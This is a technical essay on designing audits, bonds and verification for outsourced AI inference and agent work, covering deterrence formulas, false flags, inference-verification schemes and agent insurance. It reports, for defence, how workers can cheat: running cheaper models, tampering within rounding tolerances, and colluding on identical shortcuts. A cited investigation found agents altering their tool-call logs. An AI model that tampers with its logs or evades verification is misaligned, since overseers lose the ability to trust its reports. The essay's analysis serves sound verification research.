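According to *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making*, people tend to give rare events too much weight in one-off decisions based on a description, and too little in repeated decisions with feedback. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports this underweighting for events with less than a 20% chance, which would include most audits. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* explains that the underweighting is strongest when people have little experience, because a small sample often doesn't contain the rare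 event. An announced audit rate may therefore deter people well at first and less well once they have submitted a few dozen claims.

### Behaviour just after an audit

*Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* (Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues, 2009) explains that, under Bayesian updating, an audit should raise the perceived risk for taxpayers who had thought audits unlikely. Similarly, *Proactive Criminal Thinking and Restrictive Deterrence* notes that an arrest generally raises an offender's perceived risk and avoiding arrest lowers it, and that less experienced offenders give more weight to what happened most recently.

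In some laboratory experiments, by contrast, people reported less income straight after a tax audit. The usual explanation for this "bomb-crater effect" is that people wrongly think a second audit in a row is as unlikely as a second bomb landing in the same crater (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025).

Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, tested the explanation by asking 273 participants in Vienna to estimate their chance of being audited. In every round, participants received an income, decided how much to report for tax, and stated a range for the audit probability. Narrower ranges paid more, but only if they contained the true value. The experimenters reminded one group every round that the rate was always 10%. Even so, that group's estimate fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points after an audit, and the share of income they reported fell by 13.2 points.

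In a second group, participants knew only that the rate was between 5% and 15%, so being audited gave them information about it. Their estimate fell by 2.2 points, and the change in reported income was too small to distinguish from zero. In a third group, the experimenters audited the 10% of participants who had reported the least. Reported income rose by 19.2 points after an audit, apparently because those participants learned that others were reporting more than they had thought.

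It isn't clear how much of the fall in compliance comes from mistaken beliefs. People who have reported all their income can't report more after an audit, which biases the measured effect downwards. When Kasper and Rablen removed such cases, along with people who couldn't report any less, reported income in the first group rose by 7.3 points after an audit instead of falling. The perceived risk still fell, but by only 2.6 points. Kasper and Alm's *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist* found no evidence of the effect in another laboratory experiment. Mistakes about probability may also affect businesses less. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) conclude from an experiment with payroll taxes in Bulgaria that such mistakes played only a minor role.

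In the labelling market, even a small mistake could matter, because if the audit rate is set exactly at break-even, cheating would look profitable to any worker who underestimates it. The coordinator could measure these mistakes with Kasper and Rablen's method, by occasionally paying workers for an accurate estimate of the audit rate.

These experiments studied people, so they apply most directly to the people who operate AI agents. An agent that keeps no memory between jobs can't become complacent after 50 unaudited claims, but it also can't learn from an audit. Its estimate of the audit rate depends on its training and on information from its operator and the market, so the coordinator should include the audit rate and the recent audit record in the job description that the agent reads.

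## How often should work be audited?

The deterrence inequality gives the lowest audit rate that works for a given penalty. A designer usually chooses the penalty as well, and can deter cheating by auditing more often or requiring larger bonds.

### The cheapest mix of audits and bonds

Let c be the cost of an audit and k the cost of locking up one dollar until the challenge window closes. A worker who stands to lose L must face an audit rate of at least g/(dL), so deterring it costs, per claim,

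cg/(dL) + kL

The first term is the cost of audits, which falls as L rises, and the second is the cost of capital. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

L = √(cg/(dk))

In the labelling example, an audit costs $4, the worker gains $3 from a fake, and audits catch 90% of fakes. Tying up a dollar for seven days at 10% a year costs about 0.19 cents. The cheapest L is therefore about $83 ($10 in withheld pay plus a $73 bond), which gives an audit rate of 4.0%.

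| Loss if caught | Audit rate needed | Audits per claim | Interest per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 11.1% | 44 cents | 6 cents | 50 cents |
| $60 | 5.6% | 22 cents | 12 cents | 34 cents |
| $83 | 4.0% | 16 cents | 16 cents | 32 cents |
| $120 | 2.8% | 11 cents | 23 cents | 34 cents |
| $240 | 1.4% | 6 cents | 46 cents | 52 cents |

The total changes little near the minimum, so the $50 bond used so far costs only about 2 cents more per claim than the best one. The cost of locking up capital matters more. With a two-day window, the best L is $156, the audit rate is 2.1% and the total is 17 cents. If locking up money for the week costs 2%, as one bridge operator estimated for busy periods, the best L is $26, the audit rate is 13% and the total is $1.03.

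The formula puts the worker exactly at break-even, so cheating becomes profitable if d is even slightly lower than the designer thinks. Setting d to 79%, the lower end of the planted-error estimate, gives an L of $89 and an audit rate of 4.3%, and costs about 2 cents more. The formula also leaves out wrongful slashing, outside gains, the harm done by fakes that get through, and workers who can't raise $73.

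*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) studies networks in which private owners supply hardware for pay, and accounts for limits on the bond they can post. The network's designer minimises the sum of pay and audit costs, but must pay owners enough to cover their capital costs and expected losses from mistaken penalties. If owners can't post a large enough bond, the designer can instead pay them well and cut their pay for a period after a failed audit.

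When bonds are limited, auditing less often can cost more overall. In Qazi's illustration, honest work costs 10 units per period, the largest possible bond is 10, and an owner whose work is always audited must stand to lose 20. Pay then has to be about 24 in good standing and falls to 13.5 on probation. By Qazi's formulas, auditing half as often would raise the necessary loss to 40 and average pay from 23.5 to 44. Auditing every period is therefore cheaper than auditing every other period unless an audit costs more than 41 units, about four times as much as the work.

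### Cheap checks need large penalties

Checking a small part of each job lowers c, but it usually lowers d as well. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, considers an auditor who re-runs 10 of 200 training steps. To deter a worker from altering one step, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain, compared with 3.4 times for five steps and 1.5 times for ten. These ratios come from a model, and the paper's experiments did not measure deterrence.

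*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) gives a more extreme case for inference on a model with 70 billion parameters. If only one element is false, its sampled proofs have a 3 in 161 chance of checking it, so the penalty must be about 54 times the gain if every obligation is audited, and 537 times at an audit rate of 10%. For the labelling worker, who gains $3 by faking, those penalties are $161 and $1,611. Locking up $161 for a week costs 31 cents, nearly the whole cost of the cheapest mix above, and locking up $1,611 costs $3.09, more than the worker gains. Corner-cutting changes many elements, so a much smaller penalty is usually enough to deter it.

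### Auditing to catch honest mistakes

An honest worker can also deliver a bad result, for example by loading the wrong version of the model. A penalty can't deter a mistake the worker doesn't know about, but an audit can still find it before the client relies on the result. Suppose honest mistakes occur at rate b and each does harm h. An audit then prevents b × d × h of harm on average, and it pays for itself, whatever the worker's incentives, when

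b × d × h > c

Labelling audits rarely meet this condition. If false labels cost the client $20, a $4 audit would be worthwhile only if more than 22% of honest jobs were wrong. If only 1% were wrong, each mistake would have to cost more than $444. The coordinator should therefore audit these jobs mainly for deterrence.

For code, auditing everything can be worth the cost. Suppose a review costs $40, one patch in ten has a serious fault that would cost $1,000, and reviewers find half of these faults. Each review then prevents $50 of harm on average, $10 more than it costs. Reviewing only a random sample would make no sense, because the same calculation applies to every similar patch. Reviewing everything also deters cheating, provided that reviewers spot half of the fakes too and the penalty is at least twice the gain from cheating.

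This kind of audit filters out bad work only if the client waits for the verdict before using the work. The designer also has to measure d on honest mistakes, which may be easier or harder to find than deliberate fakes.

Many jobs fall between these cases, where filtering covers only part of an audit's cost. The designer can then replace c with c − bdh in the formula for the cheapest mix. If 1% of honest labelling jobs are wrong and each error costs $200, an audit prevents $1.80 of harm on average, so its net cost is $2.20. The best L falls from $83 to $62, and the audit rate rises from 4.0% to 5.4%.

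### Withheld earnings as the penalty

Lin and Zhang need far fewer audits in their Open Inference Market, because a worker risks all of its unsettled pay on every job. For a worker with no bond who completes λ jobs a day at r dollars each, their window formula rearranges to give a minimum audit rate of

p = g/(d × r × λ × W)

The required audit rate is inversely proportional to the withheld earnings, rλW. Multiplying the rate by λ, the number of jobs per day, gives the number of audits per day, g/(d × r × W), which doesn't depend on how many jobs the worker does. A worker who does ten times as many jobs has ten times as much to lose, so the probability of auditing each job can be a tenth as high.

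The minimum is 0.16 audits per worker per day if the gain is again set at the full price of a job, the detection rate is 90% and the window is seven days. Lin and Zhang double this as a safety factor, which gives 0.32, or about one audit per worker every three days. The table shows minimum audit rates without the safety factor.

| Jobs a day | Minimum audit rate | One audit per | Audits a day | Average false jobs before detection, if every job is false |
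|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.079% | 1,260 jobs | 0.16 | 1,400 |
| 2,000 | 0.0079% | 12,600 jobs | 0.16 | 14,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.00079% | 126,000 jobs | 0.16 | 140,000 |

Newcomers have no withheld earnings, so the market audits them much more often. With the safety factor, the audit rate on a worker's jth job is about 2.2/j, capped at 100%. The market always audits a worker's first two jobs, then audits the tenth with a probability of about 22% and the hundredth with a probability of about 2.2%. A newcomer that does 200 jobs a day goes through about 16 audits before its withheld earnings reach their full level. The total rises to about 21 at 2,000 jobs a day and about 26 at 20,000. The rate falls with the number of jobs completed, not with time, so a newcomer can't avoid audits by rushing through a large batch on its first day.

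For a labelling worker who does 20 jobs a day, the withheld earnings come to $1,400. An audit rate of 0.24% is then enough to deter a fake that would gain the worker $3. Audits cost about 1 cent per claim and interest on the withheld pay costs another 2 cents, compared with 32 cents for the cheapest separate bond. The saving comes from pooling, because one fake puts the pay for 140 jobs at risk, whereas a $73 bond covers only one job. A single $1,400 bond covering all of the worker's open jobs would deter faking equally well, but the worker would have to put up the money before starting.

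Pooling is a weaker deterrent when audits are slow. A worker can keep cheating until the verdict arrives but can lose the pool only once, whereas Lin and Zhang's proof adds up the expected loss on each false job as if the worker were caught at once. If audits take a day, the labelling worker can deliver 20 more fakes after the one being audited. It gains $60 from them with no added penalty, so cheating is profitable at the minimum audit rate. The safety factor of 2 solves this for verdicts that take up to half the window, or 3.5 days, even when the gain is the full price of the job.

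The schedule is also usable only if audits very rarely condemn honest workers, who would lose a week's pay each time.

### What customers receive before a cheat is caught

The last column of the table shows how little these rates protect customers. If a worker that does 2,000 jobs a day cheats on all of them, it delivers 14,000 false results on average before an audit exposes it, and it has a 5% chance of delivering more than 42,000. The average equals one window's work at every volume, because the rule sets the expected gain from cheating equal to the pay withheld over one window. The safety factor halves the average to 7,000.

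A worker that cares only about money won't deliver false results, because it can't expect to profit from them. But some workers will deliver them anyway. One may stand to gain more elsewhere than its week's pay, another may not believe the audit rate, and a third may not know that a faulty installation is making its results wrong. As such a worker takes on more jobs, the number of customers who receive bad results grows in proportion, but the number of audits stays the same.

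The forfeited pay would give customers some protection. At the minimum audit rate, it equals the price of the average number of false jobs, so the coordinator could refund the affected customers if it re-ran enough of the worker's recent output to identify those jobs. A refund wouldn't cover further harm, such as losses from a bad trade.

To protect customers directly, the designer can base the audit rate on how many false results are tolerable. Keeping the average at 100 false results requires p = 1/(0.9 × 100), or 1.1%. For the worker with 2,000 jobs a day, this means 22 audits a day, 140 times the minimum for deterrence.

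*IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing commercial language models, points out that the number of audits needed to detect cheating depends on the share of false responses, the detection rate and the confidence required, but not on the service's total volume. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit recognises a false response only 1% of the time, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider. A service that handles a billion requests a day could easily run 3,000 audits, but if they were spread over a day, the provider could deliver 100 million false responses that day.

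The same calculation shows that the Open Inference Market would be slow to catch a worker that fakes only some of its jobs. If a worker fakes 10% of its jobs and audits catch 90% of the fakes they examine, a 95% chance of catching the worker requires 32 audits, which would take 100 days at 0.32 audits a day. A worker doing 2,000 jobs a day would deliver 20,000 false results in that time.

Training has a similar problem. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) audits federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on private data and send in only their updates. Auditors re-run a client's training step using cryptography that hides the data, which is slow. Auditing 1% of steps made verification and aggregation about 99 times faster than auditing every step. The experiments audited every attack, and none passed. At an audit rate of 1%, however, a client who poisons a single update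 has a 99% chance of avoiding an audit.

### Spending a fixed budget

Auditing every job at the same rate wastes money when the gain from cheating varies between jobs. Suppose a coordinator can afford to audit eight of every 100 jobs, an audit catches cheating 90% of the time, and a cheat who is caught loses $60. Cheating gains $1 on a third of the jobs, $3 on another third and $9 on the rest. At a uniform rate of 8%, the expected loss from cheating is $4.32 per job, which deters cheating on the first two groups but not on the $9 jobs. Rates of 1.9%, 5.6% and 16.7%, respectively, deter cheating on all three groups for about the same budget.

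Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend this reasoning to people who choose what to claim, such as applicants who understate their assets to qualify for a benefit. The best policies set audit rates so that the most attractive false claims are worth about the same, and leave unaudited any claim that nobody gains by making falsely. If u is the value of a false claim, the audit rate for claim k is

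p = (pay(k) − u)/penalty(k)

Suppose an AI agent bills $10, $20 or $30 depending on whether it reports a task as small, medium or large. If an audit shows that it overclaimed, it loses the pay and a $50 bond. An agent with a small task can earn $10 honestly, so overclaiming should earn it no more than that on average. The formula gives an audit rate of 14.3% for medium claims, 25% for large ones and zero for small ones. If 60% of tasks are small, 30% medium and 10% large, this takes about seven audits per 100 honest claims, while auditing every claim at a 25% rate would take 25.

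The rates need to be slightly higher than the formula gives, because Das and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent do whatever is worst for the auditor. In one of their examples, the auditor's payoff is almost 1.9 when the audit rate is just above 25%, but only 0.25 at exactly 25%.

A fixed number of audits deters overclaiming less reliably than a fixed rate. If every agent bills for a large task, seven audits per 100 claims check only 7% of the large claims. Overclaiming then earns $24.40 on average, more than an honest claim for a small or medium task, so no agent with such a task has a reason to stop. By Das and colleagues' formula, universal overclaiming can persist whenever the budget is 12.5 audits or fewer per 100 claims, even though seven are enough while everyone is honest. The coordinator should therefore commit to the rates and keep a reserve to pay for extra audits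 if large claims suddenly become common.

Das and colleagues also let the auditor vary the audit rates with the mix of incoming claims. This doesn't improve the outcome when each audit has a cost but there is no fixed budget, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. Larger penalties do help, as in the labelling job.

Their simulations also show that deterring everyone isn't always worthwhile. The policy that maximises total welfare audits less and tolerates more false claims than the one that maximises the auditor's own payoff. In the labelling market, deterrence costs 32 cents per claim. If a fake costs the client $20, deterrence is worth paying for only if more than 1.6% of claims would otherwise be fake.

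### When uniform audits are best

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) shows that a uniform audit rate is best when every successful lie is worth the same. In its model, an agency gives a benefit to everyone whose score passes a threshold, and the score depends partly on what applicants say about themselves. The agency should never audit applicants who would have qualified whatever they said, and should always audit a report that can't be true. It should audit everyone else who passes the threshold at the same rate, because if it audited some reports less, applicants would make those reports.

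A labelling market could apply this by exempting claims that come with a zero-knowledge proof of the agreed work. If 40 of 100 claims have such proofs and the budget is six audits, the chance of an audit for each of the other 60 rises from 6% to 10%. But sorting claims this way can be difficult. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is computationally hard in general, because the agency has to know which reports could be false.

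The problem is even harder when applicants compete for a limited number of places, because one applicant's lie changes what the others receive. Auditing every winner with the same probability still deters lying if the fine is large enough. If the fine equals the value of the prize, auditing half of the winners removes any gain from lying.

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, use a uniform rate for AI inference. A randomly chosen server answers the user's request. With probability p, the protocol picks a second server at random, which runs the same request, and the user compares the hashes of the two outputs. If they match, both servers are paid and the user gets a small discount. If they differ, the other nodes in the network vote on who cheated, with a two-thirds majority needed to decide. Zhang and Wang conclude that everyone is honest in the only equilibrium if

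p > C/((1 − r)(R + S))

where C is the cost of running the model, R the reward, S the penalty and r the share of servers that a cheat controls. With the labelling job's figures and no collusion, the minimum is 6.7%. It rises to 7.4% if the cheat controls a tenth of the servers and 13.3% if it controls half. It is higher than the 5% needed with perfect audits in the running example because the formula counts the whole $4 computing cost as the gain. Each check is also expensive, since the second server earns the full $10 reward, so a rate of 6.7% costs 67 cents per claim.

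The claim that there is only one equilibrium assumes that two servers' outputs match only if both are honest or they are colluding. This is doubtful when servers substitute a smaller model, which is what the protocol is meant to prevent. Zhang and Wang make inference reproducible by fixing the arithmetic and the random seed, so two servers that independently run the same smaller model will produce identical hashes. If most servers do this, a server that joins them gets paid while doing less work and is rarely caught. Belenkiy and colleagues encountered the same problem of matching guesses when they had contractors check one another. A coordinator could guard against it by planting tasks whose correct answers it already knows.

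Zhang and Wang also say that users needn't wait for a check to finish, because rational servers will be honest. That is reasonable if the only motive to cheat is to save computation. But relying on that incentive gives no protection against a server that is broken or has something else to gain from cheating, so a client with a lot at stake should still wait.

### Why some audits must stay random

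A coordinator often has reason to suspect particular claims, such as an unusually fast response or a client's complaint. Such signs are most useful for finding honest mistakes, because a worker who doesn't know its model is faulty won't try to hide the fault. A cheat can learn which signs attract attention and avoid them.

Suppose a risk score flags ten of every 100 labelling claims, and the budget is eight audits. If all eight go to flagged claims, those claims have an 80% chance of being audited and the other 90 have none. A worker who can produce fakes that the score doesn't flag can then cheat without risk. If the coordinator instead audits five of the 90 unflagged claims at random, their audit rate is 5.6%, just enough to deter cheating when the loss is $60. The remaining three audits give the flagged claims a rate of 30%.

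Extra audits of the flagged claims may also pay for themselves by catching errors. If 30% of flagged claims are wrong and each error costs the client $20, a $4 audit prevents $5.40 of harm on average, and the coordinator should audit all ten. If only 1% of unflagged claims are wrong, auditing one prevents an average of 18 cents of harm, so deterrence is the only reason to audit those claims.

*EigenAI* combines the two kinds of checking in a similar way. Users can challenge results that look wrong, and random light audits keep some chance of inspection for operators who think their work isn't being checked. The paper requires only that this chance be above zero, which isn't enough. A 1% random audit rate would help the coordinator estimate how common cheating is, but a labelling worker with $60 at stake would lose only 54 cents on average for each fake worth $3. The random rate has to reach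 g/(dL) on every claim that a worker could profitably fake, including those that look safest.

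## What happens when auditors make mistakes?

If an auditor wrongly rejects an honest labelling worker's work, the worker loses the same $60 as a cheat. Such mistakes also weaken deterrence, because working honestly no longer guarantees that a worker keeps its bond.

If auditors condemn a share f of the honest claims they check, an honest worker loses p × f × L on average. A cheat gains g and loses p × d × L. Honest work pays at least as well when

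p × (d − f) × L ≥ g

At the lowest audit rate that satisfies this, false flags cost an honest worker an average of

g × f/(d − f)

per job. The penalty L doesn't appear in this expression, because doubling the bond and pay at risk halves the audit rate. Wrongful slashing then happens half as often and costs twice as much each time. The table applies both formulas to the labelling job, where g is $3 and L is $60.

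| Detection rate | False-flag rate | Audit rate needed | Honest worker's average loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 5.6% | None |
| 90% | 2% | 5.7% | 7 cents |
| 90% | 10% | 6.3% | 38 cents |
| 70% | 30% | 12.5% | $2.25 |
| 50% | 50% | No rate is enough | |

A careful auditor costs an honest worker little. But an auditor who catches 70% of fakes and wrongly condemns 30% of honest work reduces the honest worker's $6 profit by more than a third. If an auditor condemns honest and fake work equally often, no bond is large enough to deter cheating.

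### How many false flags can a market tolerate?

Lin and Zhang turn this into a test of whether a market can work at all. Suppose honest workers will accept losing a share ε of their income to false flags, and let γ be the gain from cheating as a share of the pay for a job. A suitable audit rate exists only if

f/d ≤ ε/γ

With a tolerable loss of 1%, a detection rate of 90% and a gain equal to the full price of the job, f can be at most 0.9%. At that limit, auditors check one of a worker's jobs about every six days and wrongly condemn one about every 700 days. Each mistake costs the worker a week's pay, which is 1% of what the worker earns in 700 days. A longer window or a busier worker doesn't change the limit, because the audit rate falls as the withheld earnings rise.

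The limit is less strict when a worker gains less by cheating. The labelling worker gains $3 on a $10 job, so γ is 0.3 and f can be as high as 3%. But the market's safety factor of 2 doubles the number of audits and therefore the number of mistakes, which lowers the 0.9% limit to 0.45%.

Lin and Zhang's proof of deterrence leaves false flags out of the honest worker's earnings. It assumes that honest and dishonest workers differ only in what cheats gain and forfeit, so the minimum audit rate it gives is g/(dL) instead of g/((d − f)L). For an auditor with a detection rate of 70% and a false-flag rate of 30%, that minimum is 7.1%. An honest labelling worker would then earn $4.71 per job and a cheat $6. Including false flags on both sides changes the criterion to

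f/d ≤ ε/(ε + γ)

When workers tolerate only a 1% loss, the correction barely matters, since it lowers the limit on f from 0.9% to 0.89%. It matters more for inaccurate judges. The safety factor also makes up for leaving out the correction, as long as f is less than half of d.

*TAO*, by contrast, subtracts false flags from the honest worker's payoff. Its ε₂ is a rate per claim submitted, so it equals f multiplied by the share of claims checked. With 5% of labelling claims checked, a detection rate of 90% and an f of 2%, the slash must be at least $68. Using f in place of ε₂ in TAO's formula would wrongly give $120, and with an f of 5% the same mistake would make deterrence appear impossible.

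### Why honest computers disagree

For model inference, most false flags would come from rounding, which varies with the order in which a processor adds numbers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that this order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. In some models, other users' requests can also affect which parts of the network process a given word. They cite an experiment by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, who sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model always picked the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), yet it produced 80 different answers.

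*EigenAI* removes this variation by fixing the chip type, the software versions and the order of every addition. In its tests, two machines with H100 chips processed 1,000 prompts, and the outputs were identical in all 10,000 runs. The special code kept 95–98% of the normal speed on the most important operations. However, outputs from H100 chips never matched those from older A100s. An H100 auditor comparing outputs byte for byte would reject every claim from an A100 worker, honest or not, so d and f would both be 100% and the audit would deter nothing. *EigenAI* therefore requires workers and verifiers to use the same chip, which excludes anyone with a different one.

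TAO instead allows mixed hardware and sets a tolerance for each operation in the network. Yao and colleagues ran the same inputs on four types of graphics card, recorded the largest differences, and multiplied them by three as a safety margin. They also calculated a theoretical limit on rounding error, which needs no calibration but is much looser for language models. A judge can use the theoretical limit alone or ask a committee to apply the measured one.

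Loose tolerances can let a cheater alter the output. To test this, Yao and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the tolerances and had it adjust the network's intermediate values until the model switched to a chosen wrong answer. They attacked an image classifier (ResNet-152) and two language models (BERT-large and Qwen3-8B), with five target answers per input.

| Tolerance | Inputs per model | Attacks that succeeded | False alarms |
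|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, allowing for errors that cancel out | 500 | About 1.5% on Qwen3-8B, none on the others | Not reported |
| Measured across graphics cards | 250 | None | None in 1,000 honest inputs |

The measured tolerances blocked every attack, even when Yao and colleagues loosened them by another factor of three. But with tolerances calculated for the worst case, in which rounding errors never cancel out, 59% of the easiest attacks on BERT-large succeeded.

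Zero false alarms in 1,000 honest runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%, which would satisfy Lin and Zhang's limit and cost the labelling worker about 1 cent per job. The evidence that attacks fail is weaker, because 250 inputs can't rule out a success rate of about 1%, and a better attack might succeed more often. The results also don't carry over to new equipment. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a new chip or software version could exceed the tolerances and trigger disputes against honest workers, so they recommend calibrating each configuration before allowing it.

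Small rounding differences can also change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. TAO can settle near-ties with a rule fixed in advance. Karvonen and colleagues instead have the checker feed the worker's complete output through a trusted copy of the model, so one different token doesn't disrupt the comparison of the rest. This is often three to five times faster than generating the text again.

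The paper's main method, Token-DiFR, requires the worker and the checker to use the same random seed, the number that determines how the model samples its tokens. The checker then knows which token it would have chosen at each step. If the worker chose a different one, the score is how much higher the checker's model rated its own token. An honest worker's tokens match more than 98% of the time, and when they don't, the margin is usually small. A worker running a cruder version of the model has larger margins on average, but its tokens may still match more than 95% of the time, so the checker needs many tokens to detect it.

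Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, keeping false positives to 1%. It reliably recognized a model compressed to 4-bit numbers within about 300 tokens. Detecting a milder shortcut, compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A labelling job with short answers might not produce that many, so an auditor would have to combine several jobs from the same worker. With a detection rate of 90%, a 1% false-flag rate would cost the labelling worker about 3 cents per job, but that rate is just over the 0.9% limit in Lin and Zhang's example.

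Small deviations are harder to detect when auditors accept results from more kinds of hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different chips, the basic method could no longer reliably detect a slightly altered sampling setting in the largest model. For the same model, results from one widely used software library differed from the reference as much as results from the milder shortcut did. The agreement determines whether using that library counts as cheating, so the client has to specify the permitted software before the job starts.

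A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs only about two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The worker must record a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model runs. A cheat can produce a correct fingerprint only by running the proper model, which removes the saving from using a cheaper one. But the fingerprint doesn't show that the model generated the text, since a worker could write anything and then run the proper model over it.

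### Judging open-ended work

Mistakes in auditing code or research can't be measured like rounding errors. Tests may reject a correct patch because it solves the problem in an unexpected way, and a reviewer may mistake an unusual method for a wrong one. The detection rate alone isn't enough to assess an auditor, because a model that rejects 62% of faulty work is useless if it also rejects 62% of sound work.

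*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) measured both error rates for a program that reads agents' logs to check whether the agents broke set rules, such as "don't send this link" or "check that the order is eligible before cancelling it". The agents came from three benchmarks: AgentDojo, where attackers plant malicious instructions; τ³-bench, where agents handle customer service for airlines and shops; and ClawsBench, which simulates office work. The table shows what the program's error rates would mean for the labelling job if everything else stayed the same.

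| Benchmark | Runs with violations that it caught | Clean runs that it flagged | Audit rate needed | Honest worker's loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 93.4% | 8.2% | 5.9% | 29 cents |
| τ³-bench | 17.9% | 1.9% | 31.3% | 35 cents |
| τ³-bench, fuller logs | 59.9% | 1.9% | 8.6% | 10 cents |
| ClawsBench | 37.5% | 5.9% | 15.8% | 56 cents |
| All three | 63.6% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 35 cents |
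| All three, fuller logs | 79.8% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 31 cents |

The overall detection rate is inflated because 60% of the violations came from AgentDojo, where the designers knew the attackers' goals and could write rules against them. On τ³-bench, the program missed more than 80% of violations with the ordinary logs. Many of the rules there depended on what a customer had agreed to, which the agent recorded only in conversation. When Hua and colleagues gave the agents a tool for recording a customer's permission as structured data, and logged other relevant details, the detection rate more than tripled. For this kind of work, better records would deter violations more than a larger bond would. ClawsBench had only eight runs with violations, so its detection rate is very uncertain.

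The false flags had two main causes. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The program flagged the email because her address wasn't on its list of permitted recipients. Missing structured information like this caused 15 of the 22 false flags that occurred with the fuller logs. The other seven came from ambiguous rules. For example, one rule required an agent to read a document before sharing it, and the program applied the rule even when the user had explicitly asked the agent to share the document.

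For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, Hua and colleagues had three language models label each run and used the majority verdict as the correct answer. Two people then labelled 30 runs from each benchmark and discussed their disagreements. The majority verdict matched the people's labels on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. Some of the "clean" labels are therefore probably wrong, which makes the program's measured false-flag rates uncertain.

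The comparison also gives a rough idea of how well such a panel would judge work. If the panel is wrong equally often about honest and false work, honest workers lose 38 cents per labelling job at 90% agreement and $1 at 80%. But with only 30 runs, the true rate behind an observed 80% could be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

All of these figures concern broken rules. Judging the quality of a literature review is harder, and Hua and colleagues leave out rules that require interpretation.

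### When the records are right and the work is wrong

An accurate verdict can't prevent a wrongful payment if the payment system doesn't check it. Sun and colleagues tested this by running 840 simulated jobs with different combinations of payment system, fault and remedy. Some systems released the money as soon as they had a valid payment authorization, without checking whether a verifier had accepted the work. When the payment was on a different blockchain from the job, the baseline systems checked that funds had been delivered, which doesn't show that the work met its conditions. Requiring a complete acceptance record for the same job and result prevented nine wrongful payments in each cross-chain set-up with checkable work.

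In the trials of the escrow in *ERC-8183*, the evaluator who approved all the non-conforming work also made the opposite mistake, paying for only eight of the 16 conforming submissions. An objective test didn't raise that number, because the worker still depended on somebody else to run it. When the worker could run the test, all 16 submissions were paid for.

If an escrow refunds the client when time runs out, an honest worker goes unpaid when the evaluator fails to rule, just as it would if its work were wrongly flagged. The false-flag rate for such an escrow must include these cases. Optimistic verification pays the worker when nobody rules, so an auditor's failure to rule lowers the detection rate instead.

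Records can also be authentic but incomplete. In Hua and colleagues' system, a rule can require the user to approve the exact command an agent runs on a computer, but the log can't show everything the command did. An agent may also try to change the log. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found agents altering the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

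### How agent insurance settles a claim

Hua and colleagues propose insurance to compensate users after an agent breaks a rule. The agent's provider registers a promise, for instance that the agent will email only people on a given list, along with a fixed payout and a reserve to cover it. The provider records hashes of the rule on a blockchain so that it can't change the terms later. While the agent works, software around it logs each tool call and sends the user signed hashes of the log.

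A user who finds a violation files a claim and posts a bond. The provider then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, who checks that the log matches the hashes and runs the rule on it. If the agent broke the rule, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If the agent didn't, the provider keeps the bond. If the log is missing or altered, the verifier rules against the provider, so destroying evidence doesn't help. Hua and colleagues tested the process with 16 claims on Base's main network, and recording a session cost less than one cent.

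The bond has to allow for false flags, because a user might file a baseless claim in the hope that the verifier gets it wrong. That is unprofitable on average if

bond > payout × f/(1 − f)

For a $100 payout and a false-flag rate of 7.4%, the bond must be more than $8. But a user who understands the rule's weaknesses can do better than average, for example by asking the agent to email an unlisted address, knowing that the program will flag it. Hua and colleagues accept claims from users who deliberately provoke a violation, because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever it is told. The provider therefore has to write rules that an honest agent can follow even when the user is trying to make it break them.

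The system also relies on the provider to install the logging software properly. A dishonest provider could trigger violations in its own sessions and pay the reserve back to itself before real users file claims.

### Appeals and abstentions

Lin and Zhang expect appeals and human review to reduce false flags, but they don't estimate by how much. Suppose every labelling worker whose work is judged fake appeals to a second judge for free, and loses its money only if both judges find against it. If each judge catches 70% of fakes and wrongly condemns 30% of honest work, and their errors are independent, appeals reduce the share of honest work penalized from 30% to 9%, but also reduce the share of fakes penalized from 70% to 49%.

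| Procedure | Fakes condemned | Honest work condemned | Audit rate needed | Honest worker's loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 70% | 30% | 12.5% | $2.25 |
| One appeal | 49% | 9% | 12.5% | 68 cents |
| Two appeals | 34% | 3% | 15.8% | 26 cents |

One appeal cuts the honest worker's loss by 70% without requiring more audits, and the second judge reviews only the claims that the first rejected. An appeal helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Sun and colleagues point out that evaluators that share models, prompts or sources can make the same errors. If the second judge is a copy of the first, it will uphold every wrong verdict, so a worker whose claim is rejected by a language model should be able to appeal to a person or to a different kind of test.

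The benefit of appeals also depends on who may appeal. If the client can appeal against acquittals too, and the losing side always appeals, the last judge decides every case. Appeals then reduce errors only if that judge is more accurate than the first.

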